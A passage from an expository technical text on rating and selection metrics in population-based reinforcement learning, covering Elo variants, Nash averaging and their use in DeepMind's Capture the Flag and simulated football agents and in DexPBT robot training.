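where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the ratings are on a scale that absorbs the factor of 400. The extra term changes sign when i and j change places, so an advantage for one player is an equal disadvantage for the other. To represent rock-paper-scissors, one can set all the ratings to zero and place the three pairs at equal distances around a circle. Each strategy then has the same advantage over the next one round.

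In the Go example, this version picks the right favourite in all three matches. Across the eight programs, it cuts the overall error in the table of predicted probabilities from 0.85 to 0.35.

Multidimensional Elo can show that a population has cycles, but it is less useful for selection. The exploit step needs one number per worker, and the extra pair of numbers describes how two particular workers match up, not which is better overall. The rating r is still an average over the population, so copies can still inflate it. Ranking by r would also leave the rock-paper-scissors example unchanged.

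### Nash averaging

Nash averaging deals with the copies. It starts from a table A in which Aᵢⱼ is the log-odds of agent i beating agent j. Imagine two people who each choose a probability distribution over the agents. Each draws an agent from their own distribution and receives the log-odds that it beats the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of distributions such that neither person can gain by changing theirs alone. There may be several, and Balduzzi and colleagues use the one that spreads its probability most evenly. Writing p\* for this distribution, the rating of agent i is its average log-odds against an opponent drawn from p\*:

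nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ p\*ⱼ.

In the earlier population of 5 rocks, 5 papers and 20 scissors, assume that the favoured strategy wins 99 percent of the time, since certain victory would make the log-odds infinite. The log-odds are then about 4.6. The equilibrium gives each strategy a third of the probability, however many workers play it, so each rock and each paper gets 1/15 and each scissors gets 1/60. A rock worker's rating is 4.6/3 for beating scissors minus 4.6/3 for losing to paper, which is zero. All the other ratings are also zero, and would still be zero with another hundred scissors, so they give no basis for copying one worker over another in the exploit step.

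If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that agent, and Nash averaging rates the rest by how they do against it. In a transitive game, Nash averaging and Elo therefore rank the same agent first.

The three Go programs fall in between. Because one of the win rates is 100 percent, the calculation uses the winning margin instead of log-odds. The equilibrium puts 62.5 percent of its weight on the value-network version, 25 percent on Zen and 12.5 percent on the policy-network version, and all three have the same rating under it. The policy-network version has the highest Elo but gets the least weight, because its perfect record against Zen matters less when Zen is a small part of the opposition.

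### What Nash averaging costs

Nash averaging needs a result for every pair of agents. Thirty workers make 435 pairs, so at 100 matches each, a single ranking takes 43,500 matches, and the workers change between rankings. Elo can use whatever matches training produces.

Nash averaging also produces many ties, since every agent with any weight in the equilibrium shares the top rating. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, treating the games as the opposing side, and found that human players tied with the best programs. Such ties can be informative in evaluation, but selection still requires another way to choose parents from among the tied workers.

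Small changes in the results can cause large changes in the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a cycle and gradually increase a transitive advantage ε. At ε = 0.5, all three agents have a rating of zero. Just above 0.5, the second agent's rating drops to −1.5, because the equilibrium has moved all its weight to the first agent, which beats the second. When win rates are estimated from a limited number of matches, a worker could go from joint first to last by chance.

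Nash averaging also cannot compensate for missing strategies. If the exploit step has already removed every worker that plays paper, rock beats every other remaining strategy, and Nash averaging will rank it first. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that the ratings are only as good as the data, and they recommend the method for diverse sets of agents, but population-based training tends to reduce diversity.

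Experiments suggest that Elo is often a better choice than Nash averaging when a true ranking exists. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking agents from a limited number of noisy scores. In its artificial data, each task gave a distorted version of a known ranking. The error measure runs from 0 to 1 and averages mistakes over 10,000 rounds. For the top three of eight agents, Elo's error was 0.009 with mild distortion and 0.050 with stronger distortion, against 0.124 and 0.285 for Nash averaging. On Atari data, the version of Elo that updates after each result had an error of 0.037, against 0.241 for the corresponding version of Nash averaging.

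Lanctot and colleagues attribute the poor results to the method's adversarial equilibrium, which concentrates on the tasks where agents score worst. Agents may rank quite differently on those tasks than on the rest. The test favours Elo, since the artificial data come from a single correct ranking and the agents never play one another. It provides little evidence about games with strong cycles, but it shows that protecting against duplicates can worsen results when there are no cycles.

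Nash averaging also applies only to games between two sides with opposite interests. Other games can have many equilibria that imply different ratings, with no efficient way to choose among them. *Deviation Ratings* avoids this choice by using coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions over all players' strategies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. The method finds the equilibrium that makes the expected gains from switching strategies as small as possible, then rates each strategy by the gain from switching to it, which is never above zero. The ratings are unique and unaffected by duplicates, and where Nash averaging applies, they match it up to a constant. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also extends protection against duplicates to games with more than two players, but selects the equilibrium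 differently.

Marris and colleagues tested their ratings as a fitness measure in a small evolutionary loop. They started with eight random policies per player, and in each round they rated the policies against one another and replaced the bottom quarter with new random ones. They then measured how far the surviving population was from equilibrium in the full game. In a zero-sum game, ranking by average payoff and ranking by deviation ratings both moved the population closer to equilibrium. In a game whose players' interests were not strictly opposed, only deviation ratings did. This is direct evidence that the choice of rating can affect the outcome of selection. However, the policies did not learn between rounds, and because the replacements were random, the loop lacked the copying that causes problems in population-based training.

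### Thresholds and ratings in recent systems

Many recent systems use win rates or Elo to decide which agents join a pool of opponents, and sometimes which ones become parents. In *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes programs that play a sumo-like wrestling game. A new program joins the main pool once it wins 60 percent of its matches against programs already there. Programs in the pool play one another for Elo ratings, with example settings of 1200 for the starting rating and 32 for K. The language model then bases the next program on the three highest-rated ones.

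A program with a 60 percent win rate is about 70 Elo points stronger than its opponents, so how strong it must be to reach that rate depends on the pool. At first the pool contains only a program that moves at random. In one example, the language model's first attempt won 47 percent against this program and the revised version won 55 percent, so neither would have qualified. The same threshold is much harder to reach against later pools.

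Accepted programs stay in the pool unchanged, so their ratings are more informative than those in a population where every agent keeps learning. After 20 improvements, Lv and colleagues had all the programs play one another, including the random one, and the newer ones generally rated higher. They also compared the final program with the random one and three written by simpler methods. The final program won every match and there was no cycle among the other four, so Elo is a reasonable summary of results like these.

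The admission rule has two weaknesses. First, the chance of choosing a program as an opponent is proportional to e raised to its rating. If the ratings are raw Elo, a program rated just 10 points above another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so a newcomer would mostly face the current leader. It could then replace the leader without facing programs that would beat it, as rock could replace scissors without facing paper. Second, a program can pass by luck. One exactly as good as its opponents wins at least six matches out of ten 38 percent of the time, and the language model keeps revising its program until one version passes. Playing more matches before each decision reduces this risk.

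*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) uses a lower threshold, adding a race-strategy agent to the opponent pool when its Elo rating exceeds the best existing agent's by 10 points. That lead implies only a 51.4 percent win probability. With K = 32, a single win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, so the rule needs ratings that average over many races. Training ends when the agent no longer improves against any of the top-ranked agents, which is a stricter test than a higher average.

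Elo ratings can also be used to select parents when there is no game. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) describes a method that starts each candidate agent at 1600 and picks parents at random, with higher-rated candidates more likely to be chosen. In place of matches, a validator compares a new candidate with an existing one on the same training examples. In the main version, verdicts with higher confidence change the ratings more. The method needs no reward during evolution, but the ratings can reflect only the validator's judgments, so a candidate that learns to satisfy the validator will rise even if it has not become more capable.

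Some work on competitive games explicitly accounts for cycles. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of three simulated drones to play volleyball. In one stage of training, a new team strategy joins the population when its win rate passes a threshold or its training reaches a step limit. The next learner faces opponents drawn from a Nash equilibrium of the updated win-rate table, so a large group of similar strategies does not dominate its training.

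They also evaluate against a Nash-averaged opponent, a method they take from the simulated-football work described later. After the final training stage, the drones beat the previous version in 71.5 percent of matches. To check whether this was just a favourable pairing, the researchers sampled ten policies from all their experiments and computed an equilibrium, which put all its weight on three of them. Against that mixture, the win rate rose from 31.4 to 47.6 percent. The drones had therefore also improved against a broader set of opponents, though they still lost slightly more often than they won.

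Another check is to train a new opponent specifically to beat the finished agent. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, includes this test alongside Elo in a benchmark of two-player fighting games such as Street Fighter. The new opponent's win rate estimates the agent's exploitability, and using the same learning algorithm for every opponent keeps the comparison between agents fair. The estimate can be too low if that algorithm fails to find a weakness. In the population of 30 rock players, every worker has a 50 percent win rate and the same Elo rating, but an opponent trained this way would soon learn to play paper and win every match.

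## How the Capture the Flag agents were selected on winning

DeepMind's Capture the Flag project is the main example of population-based training that mutated agents' rewards and selected agents on ratings. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 workers that played with and against one another. *Science* published the work in 2019. Because each worker learned from its own internal reward, the researchers could not compare workers by reward, so they used each worker's estimated probability of winning, calculated from Elo ratings.

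### The game

Capture the Flag is a mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena in which two teams each have a flag at their base. To score a capture, a player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be at its base. Players can tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. A player from the dropped flag's own team can return it to base by touching it, and a player from the other team can pick it up and keep carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

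Training matches had two players on each side. Each worker saw only its own first-person view, at 84 by 84 pixels, and chose one of 540 combined actions 15 times a second. Teammates could not communicate outside the game. The software generated a new indoor maze for each indoor match and took outdoor maps from a set of 1,000 landscapes. Workers were therefore meant to learn to help their team win on an unfamiliar map, whoever the other players were.

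### An inner and an outer objective

Winning is a poor training reward because a match lasts 4,500 steps and has only one result. Jaderberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 steps (about seven seconds) away to 37 percent of its value, and a reward one minute away to about 0.01 percent. At the start of a match, the result therefore carries almost no weight. A baseline agent rewarded only with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss failed to learn.

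The researchers therefore used two objectives. For worker p, let π be its policy, w its internal reward weights, φ its hyperparameters and ρₜ the game event at step t. The objectives are

J_inner(π | w) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the worker's team wins),

where γ is the discount factor. Both are averages over maps, teammates and opponents, and J_outer breaks ties at random. Reinforcement learning increases J_inner by changing the network's weights. Population-based training increases J_outer by copying workers and changing w and φ.

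The reward weights affect J_outer only through the worker's play, so this objective avoids the rescaling problem described in the section on training rewards.

### What the workers could change

The internal reward gave a separate weight to each of 13 events. The table lists these events and the points Quake awards for each by default. Some of the comparison agents used those points as a fixed shaped reward.

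| Event | By the worker | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picking up the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tagging a flag carrier | 2 | not an event | 0 |
| Tagging a player without the flag | 1 | not an event | 0 |

(An opponent's tag counts only if it hits the worker itself.)

Workers with evolving rewards started with weights of random size, between 0.1 and 10, instead of these points. The sizes differed from worker to worker. The initial weights were positive for everything the worker or its teammate did and negative for everything an opponent did.

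After a copy, each inherited value had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by 20 percent. This step changed much less than the explore step in the 2017 experiments, which could alter every hyperparameter at once. If the 13 reward weights change independently, about half of all copies (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51) inherit the parent's reward unchanged.

Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 also can't change its sign, so the designers decided which events were good or bad, and evolution could adjust only how much each one counted. This rules out some of the worst mutations, such as a reward for conceding captures, but it means the workers did not discover the purpose of the game from wins and losses alone.

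A new reward can affect winning only after the worker has learned from it. The researchers therefore kept the worker's settings fixed for 1,000 games (4.5 million steps) after each explore step, a burn-in similar in length to the waiting times in the 2017 experiments. The whole run lasted about 450,000 games, enough for roughly 450 burn-in periods.

Early in the run, workers had a large reward weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled relative to the other weights. Defence of the home base became more common towards the end, as one would expect from a larger penalty for conceding, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the new weights caused this.

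### Matchmaking

For each training match, the system picked one worker at random and then drew three others, favouring those of similar skill. The chance of drawing a given worker was proportional to

exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6,

where P is the Elo-based probability that the first worker beats it. A worker that the first would beat 70 percent of the time is about half as likely to be drawn as an equal, and one it would beat 90 percent of the time is about one eighteenth as likely. The system then split the four players into two teams at random.

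Close matches give a useful learning signal because the result is uncertain. They also make the raw win rate nearly useless for selection, since strong and weak workers both win about half their matches. The researchers instead selected on Elo ratings calculated from the results of training games.

### Elo for teams

Ordinary Elo rates one player against another. Jaderberg and colleagues extended it to teams by assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings:

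P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400)),

where B and R are the two sums. They chose the ratings that made the observed results most likely, counting a draw as half a win.

For example, suppose workers rated 1300 and 1100 play a team rated 1200 and 1150. The sums are 2400 and 2350, so the first team should win 57 percent of the time. It is hard to tell from one result which teammate deserves the credit. But over many matches with changing teammates, a worker that contributes little will lose more often, and its rating will fall.

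To compare two workers for the exploit step, the researchers used the ratings to predict a different match, in which two copies of one worker play two copies of the other. Each rating counts twice, so the 200-point gap between the workers rated 1300 and 1100 becomes a 400-point gap between their teams. This gives the higher-rated worker a 91 percent predicted chance of winning, instead of the 76 percent that ordinary Elo would give.

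No such match takes place during training, because the system draws four different workers for each game. (Two of them may be nearly identical just after one has copied the other.) The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that workers' ratings can be added together, which can fail if workers specialise.

Suppose 29 workers are generalists rated 1200 and one is a defender that guards its own flag very well but rarely attacks. Two generalists have a combined strength of 2400. A defender and a generalist complement each other, so their combined strength is 2500. Two defenders seldom capture a flag, so their combined strength is only 2000.

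The defender always plays alongside a generalist against two other generalists, and its team wins 64 percent of the time. The additive model therefore rates the defender at 1300. It then predicts that two defenders would beat two generalists 76 percent of the time, but they would actually win 9 percent. The exploit step would replace generalists with copies of the defender, even though defenders make a very poor team together.

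The problem partly corrects itself because, as defenders multiply, they more often end up on the same team and lose. If matchmaking is random, their rating advantage disappears once about seven of the 30 workers are defenders. Equal ratings then predict an even match between two defenders and two generalists, but the defenders would still lose 91 percent of the time.

How much this matters depends on the intended skill. If the final agent will play with strangers, results from mixed teams are the right evidence, and a population with a few defenders may be good. If it will play with copies of itself, the designers should occasionally run real matches between pairs of copies and compare the results with the predictions.

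### The 70 percent rule

Periodically, the system compared each worker with another one drawn from the population and applied a threshold of 70 percent to the predicted win probability. If d is the difference between the two ratings, the threshold corresponds to

0.7 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2d/400)), so d = 200 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3) ≈ 74.

With two copies on each side, a lead of 74 points per player is thus enough for a 70 percent chance of winning, compared with 147 points in a one-against-one game.

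In the 2018 preprint, the losing agent copies the better one if an agent's win probability is "less than 70%", but it is unclear which agent's probability this means.

One reading is that a worker copies another only if the other would beat it at least 70 percent of the time, so workers within 74 points of each other are left alone. The literal reading is that the weaker of the two copies the stronger whenever the first worker's chance of winning is below 70 percent, so even workers five points apart would trigger a copy. Copying would then be ruled out only when the first worker leads by 74 points or more, which is odd, because that is when the weaker worker has most to gain from it.

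The difference between the two readings matters for anyone reproducing the method. Suppose each rating rests on 1,000 close games and the other players' ratings are accurate. The standard error is then about 11 points for one worker's rating and about 16 for the difference between two workers' ratings. A lead of 74 points is very unlikely to be luck, but a lead of five could easily be. Selection under the first reading is therefore cautious and preserves some diversity, while under the literal reading workers copy each other often and partly at random.

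### Five versions of the agent

Jaderberg and colleagues compared their full agent, FTW ("For The Win"), with four simpler versions. FTW's network has two recurrent parts, which carry information from one step to the next. One updates at every step and the other once every several steps, which the researchers call a temporal hierarchy. The simpler versions have a single recurrent part.

For the final evaluation, the researchers fitted ratings to separate matches that also included scripted bots and human players. They fixed one bot's rating at 1000, which gave the ratings a stable reference point that those of a closed population lack. DeepMind's blog post *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) charts three of the five versions over training. The last column of the table gives the average number of flags per match in fetch, a test without opponents.

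| Version | Other players in training | Training reward | Selection | Final Elo | Flags in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | copies of itself | result only | none | near 500, the level of a random agent | not reported |
| Self-play with shaping | copies of itself | Quake points | none | below strong humans | 9 |
| Population with shaping | other workers | Quake points | Elo | not stated in the text | 14 |
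| FTW without temporal hierarchy | other workers | evolved | Elo | not stated in the text | 23 |
| FTW | other workers | evolved | Elo | nearly 1600 | 37 |

According to the games site PCGamesN, good human players were rated just over 1300 and average ones about 1050. FTW passed the average players after about 100,000 games and the good ones after about 180,000.

All three population versions selected on Elo, so the experiment varied the training reward, the network and the other players but never compared selection metrics. No version selected on internal reward, on Quake points or on results against the scripted bots, which the researchers used only for evaluation. There are good theoretical reasons not to select on a reward that workers can rescale, but these results can't show how much worse FTW would have done with such a reward as its selection metric, or whether another metric would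 have done better than Elo.

The study's comparisons each change more than one thing at a time. Moving from self-play to a population changes the opponents and teammates, and also introduces copying and automatic tuning of the hyperparameters. Replacing Quake points with evolved rewards also changes the starting rewards. Quake's points include no penalties, whereas the evolving rewards penalized being tagged and conceding captures from the first game. Some of the gain could come from these penalties rather than from evolution. A version with the same random starting weights and no mutation would have separated the two effects.

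### Fetching flags without opponents

In fetch, two players collect flags on an unfamiliar indoor map with no opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues ran 10,000 matches, each with two copies of the same agent. None of the agents in the table had trained on this variant.

The test is useful because it doesn't depend on the strength of any opponent. A worker might earn a high rating within its population by exploiting the others' weaknesses or tagging them very quickly, but neither would help in fetch. The test also uses a team of two copies of the same worker, a pairing that the exploit step rated but that never played together in training. A pair of the defenders from the example above would have done badly.

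The improvement from 9 flags to 37 shows that the agents got better at more than beating their own population. Switching from self-play to a population added 5 flags, evolved rewards added 9 and the temporal hierarchy added 14. The largest gain came from the network rather than from selection, although population-based training tuned how often the network's slower part updated.

The bots collected 14 flags at every skill level, the same as the population with fixed shaping. To see what was achievable, the researchers also trained agents on fetch alone, with rewards only for picking up and capturing flags. These agents reached 44 flags with the temporal hierarchy and 30 without it. FTW scored 84 percent as much as a similar agent trained specifically for the task.

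### Playing with and against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in five tournaments of eight people each. The organisers mixed them with agents at random and did not tell them which players were agents. The maps were new to everyone, and the players could not talk to each other.

Teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two FTW agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5 percent of the time. This fits the ratings, where a gap of 300 points per player between FTW and strong humans predicts that two agents will beat two strong humans 97 percent of the time.

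Press reports gave figures that seem much closer. PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* put the win probability at 74 percent for agent teams, 52 percent for skilled humans and 43 percent for average humans. These are averages over a varied set of opponents, not results from matches between agents and humans, and adding or removing weak players would change all three.

The matches also tested cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. Selection had rewarded cooperation only among the workers. In a survey after the tournament, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

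Selecting on win probability rewards fast reflexes as much as good strategy, so a designer interested mainly in strategy has to check how much of the result comes from reflexes. FTW agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. Their attempts succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for humans.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy by discarding some of the agents' successful tags, without retraining the agents. Against a team of medium-strength bots, the agents' win rate fell from about 100 to about 90 percent when their accuracy dropped to 40 percent. They still won more often than humans did.

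Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds, as they describe in the blog post. Strong human players won 21 percent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 percent. The delayed agents tagged about as often as the humans but captured, picked up and returned more flags. Reflexes therefore explain part of the original advantage, but far from all of it.

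Selecting on winning also did not make the agents steadily more human-like. The researchers sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types of behaviour, such as following a teammate or waiting in the opponents' base, and compared how often agents and humans showed each type. The agents were closest to humans after about 200,000 games, soon after their rating passed that of the strong players. They kept improving for another 250,000 games, but became less human-like as they did. A studio that wanted believable opponents might have preferred the earlier agents, despite their lower Elo.

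### Two professional testers

In the final check, two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents to find weaknesses that ordinary matches might miss. The testers could talk freely, and they could study the agents at length because the agents were no longer learning.

The first test used a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes.

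In the second test, the map changed every game, as in training. The testers found no strategy that won reliably. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won only 25 percent of the games and drew 6.3 percent. If a draw counts as half a win, they were about 80 rating points per player below the agents, a much smaller gap than the 300 points that separated FTW from the strong tournament players. The testers had more practice and could plan together, so "human level" depends heavily on the conditions under which the humans play.

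The agents' Elo rating did not reveal their weakness on the fixed map. In training, the map usually changed between matches, and no worker had hours to study a frozen opponent on a single map. Predictable routes therefore did little harm to the workers' results, so there was little selection against them. The 25 percent figure is more relevant for an agent meant to play on new maps. If the agent were to play repeatedly on one tournament map, its designers would need to measure how exploitable it is on that map.

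## Evolving shaped rewards in simulated football and robot manipulation

DeepMind combined evolving rewards with Elo selection again in a simpler team game. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) trained 32 workers to play two-against-two football in the physics simulator MuJoCo. As in Capture the Flag, each worker learned from its own internal reward, but it could not gain by inflating its reward weights because selection was based on Elo. Liu and colleagues also recorded how the reward weights changed alongside the agents' play, and they tested the agents on a second measure that sometimes gave different results from Elo.

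### The game and its four reward terms

A player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by spinning hard enough to hit it with an arm. Players choose an action every 0.05 seconds. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds, so it lasts at most 900 steps.

The internal reward had four terms. Two were a reward for scoring a goal and a penalty for conceding one. The other two were shaping terms that rewarded, at every step, the player's speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. No term rewarded passing or good positioning.

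Selection could change the weight αⱼ of each term j and also a separate discount factor γⱼ. The internal objective was

J_inner = E[Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ(t)],

where rⱼ(t) is the value of term j at step t. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps, or five seconds, while 0.999 gives about 1,000 steps, which is longer than a match. With a single factor, a worker that looks far enough ahead to value a distant goal must look equally far ahead when running to the ball. Separate factors remove that constraint.

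### A small threshold and slow ratings

The system drew four workers at random for each match and rated a team by the average of its members' Elo ratings. When a worker became ready for selection, the system compared it with one other worker, also chosen at random. The first worker copied the second one's network if its own predicted chance of winning was below 0.47. If d is the rating gap, the threshold corresponds to

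0.47 = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), so d = 400 × log₁₀(0.53/0.47) ≈ 21.

A threshold of 21 points is useful only if the ratings are precise. Football results depend heavily on chance, so Liu and colleagues set K, the size of the rating update, to 0.1 instead of the usual 16 or 32. A win over an equal opponent then adds only 0.05 points, and a worker needs over 400 net wins to gain 21 points.

By a rough calculation for a one-against-one game, luck alone makes a rating fluctuate by about 50 points around its true value when K = 32, so a 21-point gap would mean little. With K = 0.1, the fluctuation is about 3 points, but a rating then needs about 7,000 matches after a change in skill to cover nearly two thirds of the distance to its new level.

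Long waiting periods gave the ratings time to catch up. A worker had to process 2 billion frames of experience before it could copy another, and then 400 million more before it could be considered again. After copying, it also had to process 400 million frames before other workers could copy it.

The copying worker always took the parent's whole network, but for each hyperparameter and reward weight it was equally likely to take the parent's value or keep its own. Each value then had a 10 percent chance of changing by about 20 percent. This keeps more reward functions in the population than copying everything would. But the copied network usually continues training under a mixture of two workers' rewards that has not yet been tested in a match.

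### How the rewards and the play changed

Early in training, the players learned to run at the ball as fast as they could, and teammates crowded around it. The weight on running to the ball then fell quickly relative to the other weights. The players' average speed towards the ball fell too, and teammates spent more time at least five metres apart.

The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as learning to score first and to defend later. A worker with almost no penalty for conceding gains little from holding on to a draw, whereas Elo counts a draw as half a win. For a while, selection therefore favoured rewards that valued results differently from the selection metric. This is one reason to keep the reward and the metric separate, because the reward that helps a beginner learn fastest may not resemble the final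 objective.

The discount factors also diverged. Workers evolved longer reward horizons for goals and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, but only a short one for running to the ball.

Passes of more than 10 metres also became much more common, although the overall frequency of passes and interceptions stayed flat. These long passes eventually became as frequent as interceptions over the same distance, which did not increase. Neither the rewards nor the selection metric counted passes, so the workers must have learned long passing because it helped them in other ways, most plausibly in scoring.

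These trends do not prove that every change in a reward weight was useful. A successful worker passes on its settings together with its network, so a harmless or even slightly harmful value can spread through the population. To check for this, Liu and colleagues repeated one of their simpler experiments with three random seeds. The entropy cost and the learning rate of the critic, the network that estimates future reward, changed similarly each time, which suggests that both settings matter. Liu and colleagues do not say that the reward weights were equally consistent, so there is weaker evidence that the changes in the conceding penalty were useful.

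### A test of passing

To test for coordination directly, Liu and colleagues set up a situation in which passing clearly makes sense. One player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of the player in the centre of the pitch, and a teammate is free on the left or the right. They compared an early and a late snapshot of the same agent, counting passes and interceptions in the first five seconds of each episode, with 100 episodes per condition.

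| Training steps | Teammate's position | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | right | 56 | 27 |

Across both teams, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51. Some of the early passes may have been accidental, because the researchers counted any two consecutive kicks by the same team as a pass and report that the early agent always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate stood. The late agent chose its action based on its teammate's position and sometimes exchanged two passes in a row.

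Another test measured how much the players used information about one another. The researchers replaced part of an agent's observation, such as its teammate's position, with ten plausible alternatives and measured how much its action probabilities changed. The ball's position had the largest effect. From about 5 billion steps onwards, the other players' positions had a growing effect, and the teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's.

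### What each component added

Liu and colleagues compared versions of the agent by their average goal difference against three frozen teams from earlier experiments. They call these teams the Nash evaluators because they chose and weighted them by Nash averaging.

- Adding evolution to a basic agent improved its score soon after copying began, at 2 billion steps.
- Adding the shaping terms helped most at the start, when agents with shaping quickly began to beat an opponent that moved at random.
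- Giving the agent memory brought it level with the evaluators after 22 billion steps instead of 35 billion. Most of the benefit came from memory in the critic. With memory there already, adding it to the policy seemed to make results slightly worse, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to the other workers in its population.
- Separate discount factors brought the agent to a goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but it finished below the version without them.

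Every version with evolution selected on Elo, so this experiment, like Capture the Flag, cannot show how well another selection metric would have worked.

### Where Elo and the evaluators disagreed

Liu and colleagues chose the three evaluators from a pool of ten teams they had trained in different ways. They ran a million matches among the ten teams and applied Nash averaging, which gave weight to only three, A, B and C. The table compares these three teams' results with the predictions of the standard Elo formula.

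| Match | First team won or drew | Elo prediction for the first team |
|---|---|---|
| A v. B | 59.7% | 40% |
| B v. C | 71.1% | 52% |
| C v. A | 65.3% | 57% |

Elo ranked B first of the ten teams with 1084.27 points, C second with 1068.85 and A fifth with 1016.48. Based on these ratings, Liu and colleagues say they would have expected B to beat A 62 percent of the time, but B did so in only 40.3 percent of the actual matches. The standard formula gives about 60 percent for a gap of 67.8 points, but this discrepancy doesn't affect their argument.

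These percentages combine wins with draws, so they do not prove a cycle, although the results look like one. A beat B more often than it lost only if fewer than 19.4 percent of their matches were draws. The corresponding limits are 42.2 percent for B against C and 30.6 percent for C against A. Liu and colleagues also compared goal differences and concluded that the three teams are non-transitive. Elo's prediction for A against B would be right only if nearly 39 percent of their matches were draws.

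If the researchers had evaluated against the top three teams by Elo, they would have left out A, whose style the top-rated team handled poorly.

The disagreement appeared again among the newly trained agents. Liu and colleagues took the best team from each of five populations and ran a tournament of 50,000 matches. The version with memory in both networks and separate discount factors had the highest Elo rating, but its results against the Nash evaluators were more mixed. It had learned quickly but then finished behind a version without separate discounts. The latter version is not among the five teams listed for the tournament, so the two tests do not show a direct reversal between the same two agents. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training populations were less diverse than the evaluators. A worker with a high rating within such a population can therefore do worse against unfamiliar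 styles than its rating suggests.

### Comparing workers at different levels of difficulty

Robot manipulation has no opponent, but workers' scores may still not be comparable if each worker faces a different version of the task. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *DexPBT*, where they trained a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up a block and move it to one target position and orientation after another. An episode ended when the robot dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 targets. The measure of skill was the number of consecutive targets it reached.

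The final task allowed an error of only 1 cm, which an untrained robot almost never achieves, so each worker started with a tolerance of 7.5 cm. Whenever a worker averaged more than three successes, its tolerance shrank by a tenth, so it needed 20 reductions to reach 1 cm. At any moment, some workers had much looser tolerances than others, and selecting on the raw number of successes would have favoured them.

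Petrenko and colleagues combined the two measures. If ε is a worker's current tolerance in centimetres and N its number of successes, the selection metric is

(7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01N while ε is above 1, and

1 + N once ε reaches 1.

| Tolerance | Successes | Selection metric |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 cm | 3 | 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |
| 2 cm | 2 | 5.5/6.5 + 0.02 ≈ 0.87 |
| 1 cm | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The worker at 7.5 cm has the most successes but ranks last on the combined metric, because progress in precision dominates until workers reach the final tolerance. The first reduction in tolerance, from 7.5 to 6.75 cm, adds as much to the metric as 11.5 successes. At the final tolerance of 1 cm, all workers face the same task, and the number of successes determines their ranking.

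The formula can overrate a worker that has gotten worse, because the published rule shrinks a worker's tolerance when it does well but never increases it again. A worker that once reached 2 cm and now fails every time still scores 0.85, so it would outrank one that reliably achieves three successes at 3 cm, which scores 0.72. Occasionally testing all workers at the same tolerance would reveal such cases.

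The training reward needed fewer safeguards because Petrenko and colleagues had designed it carefully. The robot earned reward for moving its hand to the block, then for lifting the block, then for bringing it to the target, with only one of these terms active at a time. It also had to get closer than before to earn reward, so it could not collect points by hovering near the target.

Selection could adjust five weights in this reward, and in the best worker of one two-armed experiment, all five had risen by between 11 and 50 percent. Raising all rewards together has little effect, because the learning algorithm rescales them. But selection could not change the reward's penalty for fast joint movements, so the increases made that penalty relatively weaker. Petrenko and colleagues report that their policies move aggressively, at the limits of what the robot can do, and could damage a real one.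 The higher weights may have contributed to this. The selection metric counted successes regardless of how roughly the robot moved.

### Results against ordinary training

Petrenko and colleagues compared a population of eight workers with eight independent training runs with the same total compute. Every 20 million steps, the system ranked the workers. The top 30 percent continued unchanged, the middle 40 percent kept their networks but received mutated settings, and the bottom 30 percent became mutated copies of top workers.

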